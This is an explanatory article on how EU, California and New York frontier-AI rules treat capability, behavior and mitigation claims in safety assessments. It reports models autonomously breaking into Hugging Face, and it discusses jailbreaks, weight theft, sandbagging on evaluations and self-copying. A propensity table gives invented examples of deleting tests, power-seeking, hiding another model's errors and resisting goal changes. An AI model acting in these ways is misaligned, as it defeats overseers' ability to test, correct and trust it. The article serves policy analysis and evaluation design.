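# Model capability, model behavior and deployment mitigations in EU, California and New York rules for frontier AI

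## Three reasons for calling a model safe, and the laws that ask for reasons

Frontier AI regulation governs developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted such rules since 2024. The rules leave much of the judgment to developers, who must assess whether their models could contribute to severe harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by carrying out a large cyberattack, and report the results in writing to a regulator, the public or both.

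A developer that writes "the risk is low" may have any of three reasons. The model may be unable to do the harmful thing, it may be able to but tend not to, or the developer may have added safeguards against it.

A capability claim describes what a model can do when testers draw out its full abilities. This process, called elicitation, takes work because a model with a clumsy prompt or no tools looks weaker than it is. To call a model safe on this basis is to claim that it cannot do the harmful task. A behavior claim describes what a model tends to do, whatever it is able to do. For example, it may be that the model refuses requests for help with weapons or does not try to get around its overseers. A mitigation claim is that the developer's measures keep a capable model from causing the harm. These measures include filters on what the model writes, access for vetted customers only, and security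 around the model's files.

### A thousand dangerous requests

An invented example puts numbers on the difference. Suppose that testers send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help. With no safeguards, it answers 800 of them usefully. The developer then trains it to refuse such requests, and the number of useful answers falls to 80. Last, the developer adds a filter, a separate program that reads each answer before the user sees it. The filter stops 95% of the remaining 80, and 4 get through:

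1,000 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 4

The developer can now truthfully write that its product gives useful help on 0.4% of dangerous requests. Behind that result, the 800 measures capability, the 80 measures behavior, and the drop from 80 to 4 measures a mitigation. A much weaker model, with no refusal training and no filter, might also give only 4 useful answers to the same 1,000 requests, even after testers have tried hard to get more out of it. Its developer could publish the same 0.4% and the same conclusion, but the two products would respond very differently if something went wrong.

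| Event | Useful answers, capable model with safeguards | Useful answers, weak model without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 4 | 4 |
| The filter fails | 80 | 4 |
| A jailbreak defeats the refusals only | 40 | 4 |
| A jailbreak defeats refusals and filter | 800 | 4 |
| A thief runs a copy of the weights | 80 | 4 |
| A thief retrains the copy to stop refusing | 800 | 4 |

If the filter fails, the refusals still work, and the count goes back to 80, twenty times the published figure. A jailbreak, which is a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse, brings the count back to 800. The filter still stops 95% of those, so 40 get through. This assumes the filter works as well on jailbroken answers as on ordinary ones. It may not, because a jailbreak that also makes the model encode its answers could get all 800 past the filter.

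Stolen weights are worse than a broken filter, because the developer can repair a filter but can't take back a stolen copy. The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who has a copy can run it on other computers without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. The copy will still refuse requests at first, because the refusals were trained into the weights, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing. After that, only the capability figure of 800 still applies.

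Repeated attempts have a similar effect, more slowly. If lapses in the refusals and the filter were random on each attempt, a user repeating one of the 800 requests the capable model has the knowledge to answer would succeed once in 200 tries on average, and would have about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. The weak model lacks the knowledge to answer the other 996 requests, however often the user asks.

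So the capability claim is the most robust of the three, if it is true. Its weak point is the measurement. The column of fours holds only if the testers found everything the weak model could do, and only until somebody gives the model better tools or trains it on expert material.

All of this concerns misuse, where a person asks for the harm. When nobody asks for it, the case for calling a model safe depends more on claims about its behavior, but a count of refused requests gives little information about a model that acts unprompted. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had autonomously broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside their test environment.

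### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 and takes effect in stages. Part of it concerns "providers" of general-purpose AI models, meaning the developers that place such models on the market. Article 2 covers providers that place these models on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country (text reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

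A provider's duties under the Act depend on how much computation was used to train the model. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025), providers have transparency and copyright duties for models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25 operations, a model currently counts as having systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. CSET reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were already above the higher threshold in 2025.

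These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. According to Gao, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

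The Office has begun to use the mildest of these. On August 24 it sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. The date comes from Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office. Mätzler reads the questions as a sign that the Office expects companies to have their documentation ready (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the Act "is fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

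It is less certain whether the Office can check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. News of the Hugging Face break-in reached Brussels through a company blog post, as Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained, according to Gao.

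One amendment has come into force since the model rules began to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines* (2026). Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that it delayed the rules for certain high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028. The duties of model providers were already in force, and the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site.

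The Omnibus also affects model developers because the AI Office now has exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, according to the European Parliament's summary of the amendment. A filter like the one in the example is often part of the product around the model, so one office can examine both the filter and the model.

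### The Code of Practice

The Act is vague about what it means to "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies the detail. Only its safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk; the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. Providers must always consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

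The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and a company that signs and follows it has less to prove by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must still meet all the Act's requirements and show compliance in some other way (European Commission, *General FAQ*, 2025). Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code alone. Signatories can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

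In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are the best known. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025 and is not on the list.

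A signatory with a systemic-risk model must give the AI Office two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes in general how the company assesses risk and what level of risk it accepts. The Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) applies that framework to one model and justifies the decision to release it. Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk, as CSET points out, but they must set it in advance.

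The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities from its "propensities", meaning its inclinations, and from its "affordances", meaning what its configuration and setting make possible, such as access to tools. These categories do not match the three claims exactly. For example, the Code lists refusal training as a safety mitigation because developers use it to reduce risk. But refusal training works by changing the model's tendencies, and the change stays with the weights when they are copied. The 80 in the example therefore measures behavior, even though a mitigation produced it.

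### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law is a pared-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required shutdown capabilities and annual outside audits.

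Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after reaching a deal with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the 2025 text and replaces it with a new article, much of which matches California's law word for word. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 are therefore often wrong about the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

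The two states cover the same developers. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there. SB 53 has no such limits, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that it may apply outside California.

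Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This list is narrower than the EU's. It omits manipulation, and its cyberattack clause appears not to cover a hacker who closely supervises the model.

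### Who receives what

The documents have similar names in the EU and the two states but go to different readers. In the table, DIGIT is New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Document | Source of the duty | Who produces it | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | Code | Signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of its confirmation |
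| Model Report | Code | The same, for each model | AI Office, before release |
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public, on the company's website; yearly review |
| Transparency report | SB 53, RAISE Act | All frontier developers | The public, no later than deployment |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | SB 53, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services or DIGIT, normally every three months, in confidence |
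| Critical safety incident report | SB 53, RAISE Act | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; DIGIT within 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | DIGIT, at least every two years |

In Europe, the fullest account of why a model is acceptable goes to a regulator, and the public may see very little of it. Signatories publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and not at all for models that qualify as similarly safe to others or safer, a limit that CSET criticizes. In California and New York, the main documents are public from the start, but the transparency report contains only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and the developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Both states let developers include the required information in a system card, which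 many companies already publish with each model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

Only large frontier developers have to include those risk summaries. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It can meet this requirement without making any claim about capability, behavior or mitigations. If it comments on catastrophic risk, both laws forbid a materially false or misleading statement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

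In the thousand-request example, theft of the weights can raise the number of useful answers from 4 to 800. But both state laws count unauthorized access to the weights as a critical safety incident only once it results in death or bodily injury (S. 8828 for New York; AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, for California). A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has been harmed therefore does not have to report it to either state on that ground.

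California's and New York's penalties are modest next to the EU's, where a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover. California's Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement or breaking the company's own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the law's earlier text.

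New York adds a registration duty that California lacks. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company, its offices, main owners and contact persons. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day a statement is missing. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

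Both offices are new to this work. DIGIT got its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The federal government also opposes state rules of this kind. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply wherever federal law preempts it.

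## Capability: what the model can do

Under the AI Act, the Code and the two state laws, a developer's heavier duties begin once its model is highly capable, or once the training was so large that lawmakers assume it is. Only the Code sets rules for how rigorously a developer must test its model.

### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

The capabilities that matter under the Act are "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition also appears in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025).

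Article 3(65) uses the definition of high-impact capabilities to define systemic risk. A risk is systemic only if it is specific to those capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Mass-produced spam would probably fall outside the definition however much damage it did, because models without high-impact capabilities can also write it.

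The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative. A model that led the field in 2025 could be far behind by the end of 2026 without losing any abilities. Read literally, the definition would no longer cover that model, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. A fixed threshold prevents this in practice. Article 51, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a model's training total never goes down.

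*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act describes computation as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The total computation counted includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. Better training methods let developers get the same capabilities from less computation, so Article 51 requires the European Commission to change the computation threshold or add benchmarks when necessary.

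A provider can contest the presumption, but under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). It might argue that an inefficient training run used 2 × 10^25 operations and produced a mediocre model. A provider that conceded the model's abilities and pointed to its filters would not meet this requirement.

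The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, and the types of input and output. Recital 111 also lists the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it has access to. Two models with identical abilities could therefore be treated differently because one has far more users. Neither list includes a model's tendencies or its safeguards.

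### The states' threshold of 10^26 operations

California and New York decide which models to cover based only on the computation used to train them. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if it can show that the model is weak, and neither state can designate a strong model trained with less computation. New York's original act also required computing costs above $100 million. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

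California may change the number. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the definitions. The recommendations could include criteria based on capabilities, according to *SB 53*, the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Only the Legislature could adopt the recommendations.

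The EU and California also describe total training compute differently. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the main training run, 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and 3 × 10^25 on generating synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 by the EU method in Recital 111. SB 53's text, as AGORA reproduces it, includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention generating data. If the developer may leave out synthetic data generation, the total is 8 × 10^25 and the model is not a frontier model in California.

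The state laws address a model's actual abilities through the framework that a large frontier developer must publish. The framework has to describe thresholds for identifying whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A threshold here is a level of ability, chosen beforehand, at which the developer takes further action. The statute next lists applying mitigations based on the results, so a developer has to assess the abilities before it chooses safeguards.

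New York's wording is slightly more demanding. California's framework describes how the developer "approaches" these matters, while New York's "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Both states let the developer choose which abilities to measure and where to set the thresholds. One company could set its threshold at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and another at helping an expert design a new one. A model that could do the first but not the second would cross only the first company's threshold.

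### Risk tiers in the Code

The Code is much more specific, listing 14 kinds of capability in Appendix 1.3.1 that may be sources of systemic risk. Some are dangerous if a user misuses them, such as offensive hacking, manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Others matter more when a model acts on its own: operating autonomously, planning over long periods, evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research. The list also includes general skills such as learning new tasks, using tools and controlling physical systems. It is not exhaustive, and signatories use it to identify the risks of a particular model.

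The list leaves out tendencies and circumstances. For example, it includes the ability to deceive people but not a tendency to do so, which counts as a propensity.

The list matters because signatories must build their risk criteria on capabilities. Under Measure 4.1, they define "systemic risk tiers" for each risk they have identified. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may also include propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, signatories may not replace the tiers with other criteria.

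In the thousand-request example, a developer might set its tiers at 100, 500 and 950 useful answers, counted without safeguards. The capable model gives 800, so it is in the second tier, even though its refusals and filter reduce the final count to 4. The weak model also has a final count of 4, but it reaches no tier. If a later model gave 970 useful answers, the developer would have to define another tier above 970. The developer would probably also need a harder test, since the count on this one cannot exceed 1,000.

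Reaching a tier does not by itself stop a release. The company's framework must describe the safeguards required at each tier and give an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company must also leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed, and mitigations that fail.

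Capability is a less natural starting point for loss of control, where much of the worry is about what a model tends to do. Still, a tier defined only by a tendency to resist shutdown would not meet Measure 4.1. The developer has to start with a capability, such as the model's ability to copy itself to another computer, and may then add the tendency.

Low capability can also release a signatory from duties. A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. A signatory also doesn't need external evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The Code disregards minor gains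 in ability that don't materially raise the risk. The two models must also have no known differences, such as in propensities or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

### How hard to test

Claims about a model's capabilities are reliable only if testers have tried hard to disprove them. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Testers must minimize the risk that they draw out less than the model can do, or that the model deceives them during the test, including by sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). The appendix suggests giving the model more computation for each answer, better prompts, tools, fine-tuning, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps.

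At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who would misuse the model in the developer's own risk scenarios, and the expected conditions of use, including the tools that products built on the model will give it. Persistent questioning may be enough if the scenario is a novice with a chat window, but testers have to fine-tune the model if the scenario is a well-funded group with stolen weights, because the group would. Signatories write the scenarios themselves, so a company that leaves out the well-funded group also lowers the standard for its tests.

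Even the number of attempts can change the result. If a model solves a hacking exercise in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12, so both figures could describe the same ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a coding model in February 2026, reports both kinds of measurement. On professional hacking exercises, OpenAI measured success within 12 attempts. On CVE-Bench, a set of real weaknesses in web applications, it measured success on a single attempt, averaged over three runs, to see how consistent the model was.

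Tools raise a similar problem. OpenAI turned off web browsing when it tested Codex on fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, to avoid contamination, where a model finds answers instead of working them out. But Codex users can turn on internet access, and the model might do better with a browser. Under the Code's rule on conditions of use, a signatory that relied on such a score would also need to test with the browser.

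The Code also covers which versions of a model to test. A developer usually has several, and the one it sells has had the most safety training. For risk assessment, the Code's glossary generally defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and their counterparts with few or no safeguards. A signatory therefore can't support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability by testing only the product that refuses harmful requests. For comparisons with a reference model, however, "model" means a single version.

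The glossary's definition of elicitation is less helpful because it treats capabilities and propensities alike. It covers work to enhance a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that testers can measure the full range that "can likely be attained". This makes sense for capabilities, because better prompts and tools reveal what the model could already do or could easily come to do. But if testers fine-tune a model until it lies, they have shown that someone could make it lie and learned little about how often it lies in ordinary use. A developer that reports results from a "fully elicited" model should therefore explain whether it was eliciting capabilities, propensities or both.

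These rules apply to the full assessment that signatories must complete before placing a model on the market, but lighter evaluations during development need not follow them. Recital 111 of the Act notes that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

### When a refusal looks like inability

Safety training can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about making a pathogen, of which it could answer 60 correctly. It refuses 30 questions, 18 that it could have answered correctly and 12 that it couldn't, which leaves 42 correct answers and 28 wrong ones. The model scores 42% if the testers count refusals as wrong answers, and 60% if they exclude them.

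| Treatment of the 30 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 42 of 100, or 42% |
| Leave them out | 42 of 70, or 60% |
| Count them as right | 72 of 100, or 72% |

If the developer's threshold is 50%, counting refusals as wrong answers puts the model below it. The developer could then report that the model lacks an ability that it has but refused to use. This would present a result about the model's behavior as a result about its capability. Once a jailbreak or fine-tuning removed the refusals, the model would score 60%.

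Leaving out the refusals gives the right figure here only because they are evenly spread. Suppose the model instead refused 30 questions that it could answer, perhaps because they were the most useful to an attacker. It would then get 30 of the other 70 right and score 43% with refusals left out, or 60% with refusals counted as right. Counting refusals as right prevents them from hiding an ability, but it can overstate the ability, as it does in the table.

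OpenAI met this problem in its test of tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It had created the multiple-choice questions with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to cover all five stages of making a biological threat. The models sometimes refused, or gave a "safe completion", which is an answer that leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI counted these responses at the following rates:

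| Model | Refusals or safe completions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.3% |

According to OpenAI, the 30% rate explains an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-Thinking's performance. Someone who saw only the chart could have concluded that this model knew less biology than the models next to it. When OpenAI decides internally whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals and safe completions as successes to avoid underestimating the model. If the chart counts them all as failures, the internal score would be 30 percentage points higher than the published one for GPT-5.2-Thinking, but only 0.1 points higher for GPT-5.2-Codex. On OpenAI's other biology tests, the rate was below 4% for every model.

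The best way to prevent refusals from lowering capability estimates is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The Code requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model if one exists. Signatories must also provide enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The Code does not prescribe how to score refusals that remain. OpenAI's method is cautious but produces some false alarms.

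OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology, so the biology score did not decide its classification. The company also rated the model High in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence for that rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High capability, and it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that capability out. When testers can't show that a model is unable to do something, it is sensible for the developer to assume that it can. The rating later figured in a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework.

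Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a standard for elicitation. A developer has to describe its thresholds and summarize its assessments, but neither law requires it to test a version without refusals, allow several attempts or match the skill of an attacker. SB 53 encourages, but does not require, disclosures that meet or exceed industry best practice. The developer in the invented example could publish the score of 42% and state that the model had not reached its threshold of 50%. If the developer had promised in its framework to correct for refusals, it would be breaking that promise. Otherwise, a regulator would have to show that the statement was materially misleading, and the developer could answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

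### How "dangerous capabilities" left SB 53

An earlier version of SB 53 had a separate definition of "dangerous capability", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, 2025. The term meant "the capacity of a foundation model" to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, conduct or assist in a cyberattack, commit certain serious crimes with limited human intervention, or evade the control of its developer or user. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm from an incident involving such a capability.

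The committee wanted the bill to make more use of the term, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to its amendments. They would have required developers to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities as well as for catastrophic risks. Each transparency report would have had to state whether the model had reached either kind of threshold and explain why the evidence led to the stated results. Developers would also have had to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached a threshold of either kind. The committee argued that outside experts could then test a model against the same thresholds and check the developer's account.

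Under the earlier text of the bill, a developer would have had to explain how it excluded from its safety protocol any models that do not pose material catastrophic risks. Another committee amendment changed this to models that are incapable of posing such risks. A developer could no longer have justified an exclusion by pointing to a model's good behavior or strong filters.

Most of this had been removed by September 5. The committee's September analysis lists the "collapsing" of the definition of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk among the changes made to address opposition concerns. The combined definition now refers to an incident involving "a frontier model doing" one of the listed acts.

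The new verb changes less than it seems to, because to judge the risk, a developer must still consider what the model is able to do. The committee continued to describe each of the listed acts as a capability. The framework must also contain thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, so the concept of capability remains in the law even though the defined term was removed.

The loss of the reporting duties matters more. Under the July version, the developer of the capable model with 800 useful answers would have had to disclose that the model had reached a capability threshold, even if safeguards kept the catastrophic risk low. The enacted law requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A developer may read "results" to mean only the final judgment on risk, after accounting for refusals and filters. The Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025),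 supports a broader reading. It describes the transparency report as covering whether the model attained "any denoted risk thresholds", but the statute contains no such wording.

The same amendments narrowed the list of acts by replacing "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" with a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Under the amendments, reaching a dangerous threshold for the first time also no longer counts as a critical safety incident.

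## Behavior: what the model tends to do

A model may have a dangerous ability but rarely or never use it unless someone asks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that has strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people, and is therefore less likely to succeed at persuasion.

Of the four texts, only the Code lists model tendencies for developers to examine. The AI Act mentions alignment briefly, and the state laws deal with harmful acts.

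### The Code's ten propensities

Appendix 1.3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists ten propensities, or tendencies, shown here with invented examples.

| Propensity | Example |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | Told to fix a program that fails a test, the model deletes the test |
| Misalignment with human values | Asked how to raise productivity, it recommends secretly filming staff |
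| Using capabilities in harmful ways | It frightens a customer into buying insurance |
| Hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources | It invents a court case |
| Discriminatory bias | It ranks identical job applications differently by name |
| Lack of performance reliability | It solves a task one day and fails it the next |
| Lawlessness | It copies private records because that is the fastest way to finish |
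| Goal-pursuing, harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking | It gives itself extra permissions so that nobody can stop its task |
| Colluding with other AI models or systems | Assigned to check another model's work, it hides that model's errors |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Two purchasing agents of one company bid against each other |

The list includes both ordinary product faults, such as inventing court cases, and much more serious behavior, such as resisting changes to the model's goals. A model that resists such changes could stop its developer from correcting any of its other faults.

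Signatories use the list to identify a model's systemic risks. Measure 3.2 then requires them to evaluate the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". The "and/or" seems to let a signatory test only capabilities. That may be reasonable for weapons risks, because the bad intention comes from the user.

Relying on capability tests alone would be harder to defend for loss of control, which the Code defines as the risk of humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The causes the Code names include misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking. Measure 3.2 also requires methods appropriate for the risk, so a signatory whose model can escape control would probably have to test whether it tends to try. If the model clearly lacked that ability, capability tests might be enough. In either case, the evaluations must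 include open-ended testing, partly to find unexpected behavior.

Measure 7.1 requires every Model Report to contain a high-level description of the model's propensities, but the description need not include any measurements. The signatory must update the report if those propensities change materially, for example through further training.

The Code defines deception as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so nobody has to prove that the model meant to mislead. The definition includes behavior in pursuit of goals that involve evading oversight, such as detecting an evaluation and underperforming, which makes a model look less capable than it is. A model might also detect an evaluation and behave better than usual, which makes it look safer than it is. The Code doesn't give that example, but it would fit the phrase "otherwise undermining oversight".

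### The specification of intended behavior

Measure 7.1 also requires a specification of how the developer intends the model to operate. The specification must state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. It must also include the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's first message.

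A specification describes how the developer wants the model to behave. It is not evidence of what the model does, but it gives readers a standard for judging test results. If a model deletes a file without asking, readers can check whether the developer wanted it to ask. The Code does not explicitly require signatories to score the model against its specification.

The system prompt can change a model's tendencies. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses system prompts to move a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for traits such as risk aversion. Companies that build products on a model often write their own system prompts, so a tendency that the developer measured with one prompt may be weaker or stronger in their products.

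### Alignment in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page reproduces the EU AI Act's main statement on model behavior. The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that international approaches have identified. It also says that a model's reliability, fairness and autonomy, and the potential to remove its guardrails, influence systemic risk.

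Recitals help courts and regulators interpret an EU law but do not create duties. The Act's binding definition of systemic risk requires a link to high-impact capabilities, so a badly aligned but weak model would probably fall outside it.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* is binding and sets out the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. Every provider it covers must describe what its model "is designed to optimise for". If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also describe, where applicable, its adversarial testing and its "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

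These items concern what the developer did to the model, and a provider could describe its alignment training without showing that it worked. The annex also requires evaluation results, which might show this, but it does not require any evaluation to cover behavior. A provider that has not signed the Code therefore has only the Act's general duty to evaluate its model, and no explicit duty to test the model's tendencies.

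### Whether good behavior can make a risk acceptable

The Code's capability-based risk tiers make it harder to accept a risk because of the model's good behavior alone. But Measure 4.1 also lets signatories add propensities to a tier, which can determine whether the risk is accepted.

Suppose a model copies itself to another computer in 80% of attempts when testers tell it to, but never tries in 10,000 tasks where nobody mentions copying. Company A sets its tier at a 50% success rate when the model is instructed to copy itself. The model reaches that tier, so the company must apply the safeguards its framework requires there. Company B's tier requires the same success rate and at least one unprompted attempt per 1,000 tasks, so the same model does not reach it.

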